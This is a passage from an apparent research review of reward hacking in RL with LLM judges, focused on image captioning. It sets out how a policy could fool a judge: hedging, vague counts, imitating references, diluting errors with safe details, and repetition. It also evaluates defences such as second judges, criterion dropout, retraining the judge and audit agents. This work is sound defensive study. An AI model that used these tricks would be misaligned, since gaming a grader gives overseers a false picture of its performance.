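| Imitating the reference | Agreement removes a difference, even when both captions are wrong | No measurement in captions |
| Packing doubtful claims together | The judge records only the dominant error in each difference | No measurement in captions |

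Among the ways a policy might exploit the judge, hedging has the most direct evidence. However, *ClaimDiff-RL* does not report how often the policy hedged before reinforcement learning. Training may have caused the hedging, or the policy may have hedged already and the penalty suppressed it.

The penalty applies only to a fixed list of expressions, so a policy can be vague in other ways. For example, "several chairs" isn't on the list, and it avoids the risk of a wrong count. Caption models already write such phrases, so they could come up often in training. If 30% of captions contained an imprecise count and the judge passed half of those even though the photograph was clear, a step with 256 captions would produce about 38 undeserved passes. The printed prompt also has no rule against text addressed to the grader, but captions rarely contain such text, so a policy is less likely to find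 that trick by chance.

Long captions alone don't prove exploitation, because true details that the reference lacks can be useful. The relative reward also produced the best scores on counting and spatial relations. But models have exploited related rewards. In the video study by Gao and colleagues, the policy wrote redundant details until the researchers limited the credit for them. The models trained by Chen and colleagues replaced details with trivially true statements.

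The policy never sees the references, but it may be able to guess what they contain and imitate them, because it first learned to write captions from Gemini, which also wrote the references. Zhu and Kang's policies did something similar when they matched wrong answer keys made from their own mistakes.

Under the candidate-only reward, imitation and dilution would work best together. A caption that agreed with the reference on every point would receive only the neutral reward for an empty list. A caption that matched the reference's wording on doubtful points and added a few harmless details that the reference lacked could earn the full reward of 1, even if it shared several mistakes with the reference.

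Training logs could show whether the reward rises because the captions improve or through dilution. If the captions improve, the weighted error total should fall, whereas under dilution it should stay about the same while the number of differences grows. *ClaimDiff-RL* charts the reward, the caption length and the errors in the reference, but not the number of differences. To test for imitation, researchers could plant believable false details in captions by Gemini, fine-tune the policy on those captions, and count how often it repeats the details when the references also contain them.

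### The missing rule against repetition

A trained model might also exploit the judge by repeating itself. *ClaimDiff-RL* states in its main text that the judge's prompt treats repetition as an error. However, the prompt in its appendix, which the paper describes as complete and verbatim, has detailed rules about hedging but none about repetition. Only the prompts for the whole-output scores mention repetition, as part of clarity.

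Either the description is wrong or the researchers trained with a different version of the prompt. If they used the printed version, the judge could still record repetition as a minor style lapse, but the prompt contains no instruction to do so. A repeated true statement also doesn't conflict with the reference, so the judge may never list it.

The reward formulas count differences rather than sentences, so repetition wouldn't automatically raise the reward. It would mainly make the captions longer without a penalty. That matters for the comparison between rewards, because the whole-output runs had an instruction against repetition and the difference-based runs, which produced longer captions, apparently didn't. The paper's appendix also lists repeated safe details as a possible exploit. A program could measure repetition in the published captions without a judge.

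### A second judge that never gives rewards

Researchers have tested several defences, though none of the tests below used a difference-based reward. The simplest defence is to have a second judge score the policy regularly without supplying the reward. Yang and colleagues did this in *Rubric Dropout*, where GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy every 20 steps on prompts from a separate benchmark.

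In the medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges can't produce this pattern, so the divergence is better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap between the scores. The second judge cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every reward.

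This defence shows when to stop training, but it doesn't prevent exploitation. It also fails if both judges share a weakness, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the evaluating judge's scores indicated excellent progress, so people need to read some of the outputs too. For *ClaimDiff-RL*, GPT-5.2 could count errors at regular intervals, and people could check a sample of the captions where its results differ from Gemini's.

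*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also tests a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses given the checklist, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are under the same policy without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the checklist's requirements. Across four runs, this measure closely followed the three-model panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Captioning has no checklist, so applying the measure there would first require a substitute.

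### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a criterion more easily when that criterion counts toward the reward at every step. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random 30% or 50% of each checklist's criteria when they calculated the reward, and changed which ones they left out at each step. They used the same criteria for all 16 responses to a prompt, so the scores stayed comparable.

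Dropout raised the second judge's scores late in training by as much as 3 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones, but it hardly changed the peak scores and did not prevent the decline. For the largest model on scientific questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with about 30% dropped and 16.4 points with about 50% dropped. One small model gained nothing on medical questions at the higher rate.

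Dropout only slows exploitation, probably because on average it favours the same responses as the full checklist. It mainly adds noise to the advantage of responses that depend on a single criterion, so the model can still gain reward from a trick that satisfies many criteria at once.

Dropout would be harder to apply to difference-based grading, because each caption has its own list of differences. Dropping items at random from each list would make the eight captions less comparable. A developer could ignore one kind of difference for the whole group, such as colour at one step and counts at the next, but would first have to sort the judge's free-text labels into kinds. Even then, dropout wouldn't stop dilution, because dilution comes from the formula rather than from any one kind of difference.

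### Repairing the judge and the reward

Developers can also train the judge on the outputs that fooled it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false acceptances during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found patterns that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The test covered only one combination of policy and judge.

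This fits what happened when Lyu and his co-authors blocked individual patterns. Repairing one weakness lowers its exposure, and another pattern then has the highest exposure. The repair is worthwhile if the next pattern is rare enough that the run ends before the policy finds it, but a long run will probably need several rounds of repair.

Developers can look for weaknesses in the grading criteria before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write bad responses that satisfied every item on a checklist. One such response correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The same model, in separate roles, then confirmed the defect and revised the checklist, and the process repeated for up to seven rounds. Policies trained with the repaired checklists did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method relies on a model to predict what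 a policy might do, and it doesn't correct a judge that misapplies a good criterion.

A similar check of the reward formulas in *ClaimDiff-RL* takes only arithmetic. Safe detail can dilute a caption's errors because each caption's reward is divided by its own number of differences. Dividing by the same number for all eight captions of a photograph would prevent this in the candidate-only reward without changing the judge. The score would then act like a count of errors, so false reports of errors by the judge would lower the scores of detailed captions more. Under the relative reward, safe detail could still raise the score, because the judge might record it as something the reference omitted.

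Another option is to replace the judge with a trusted grader at some training steps. In the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, using a correct grader at every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required a correct grader at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. For captions, the trusted graders would have to be people. With 32 images per step and 200 steps, they would need to grade 25,600 captions.

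### Auditing the policy's own outputs

A judge's error rates can shift as the policy changes, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Only seven of the 58 studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It compares early and late outputs, looks for a feature that has become more common in high-scoring ones, and narrows down when the change began. The researchers didn't tell it which preference they had planted. The agent flagged all six exploited runs, and its best version dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read the logs step by step, each missed three of the six. Every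 run in this comparison involved exploitation of a single planted preference, so the comparison didn't test for false alarms or for several habits developing at once.

Auditors of a caption judge could use the exposure rule to decide what to check first. Every 25 or 50 steps, they could sample captions, especially of difficult photographs, and have people mark the claims that the judge should have faulted but didn't. They would group these misses by kind, such as imprecise counts or misread signs, and multiply how often each kind appears by how often the judge lets it pass. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses per starting model, about 5% of what a single run generates, to measure how often patterns appeared. People can't check that many captions by hand, but a program could count the common patterns, and the auditors could then test the judge on a few hundred examples.
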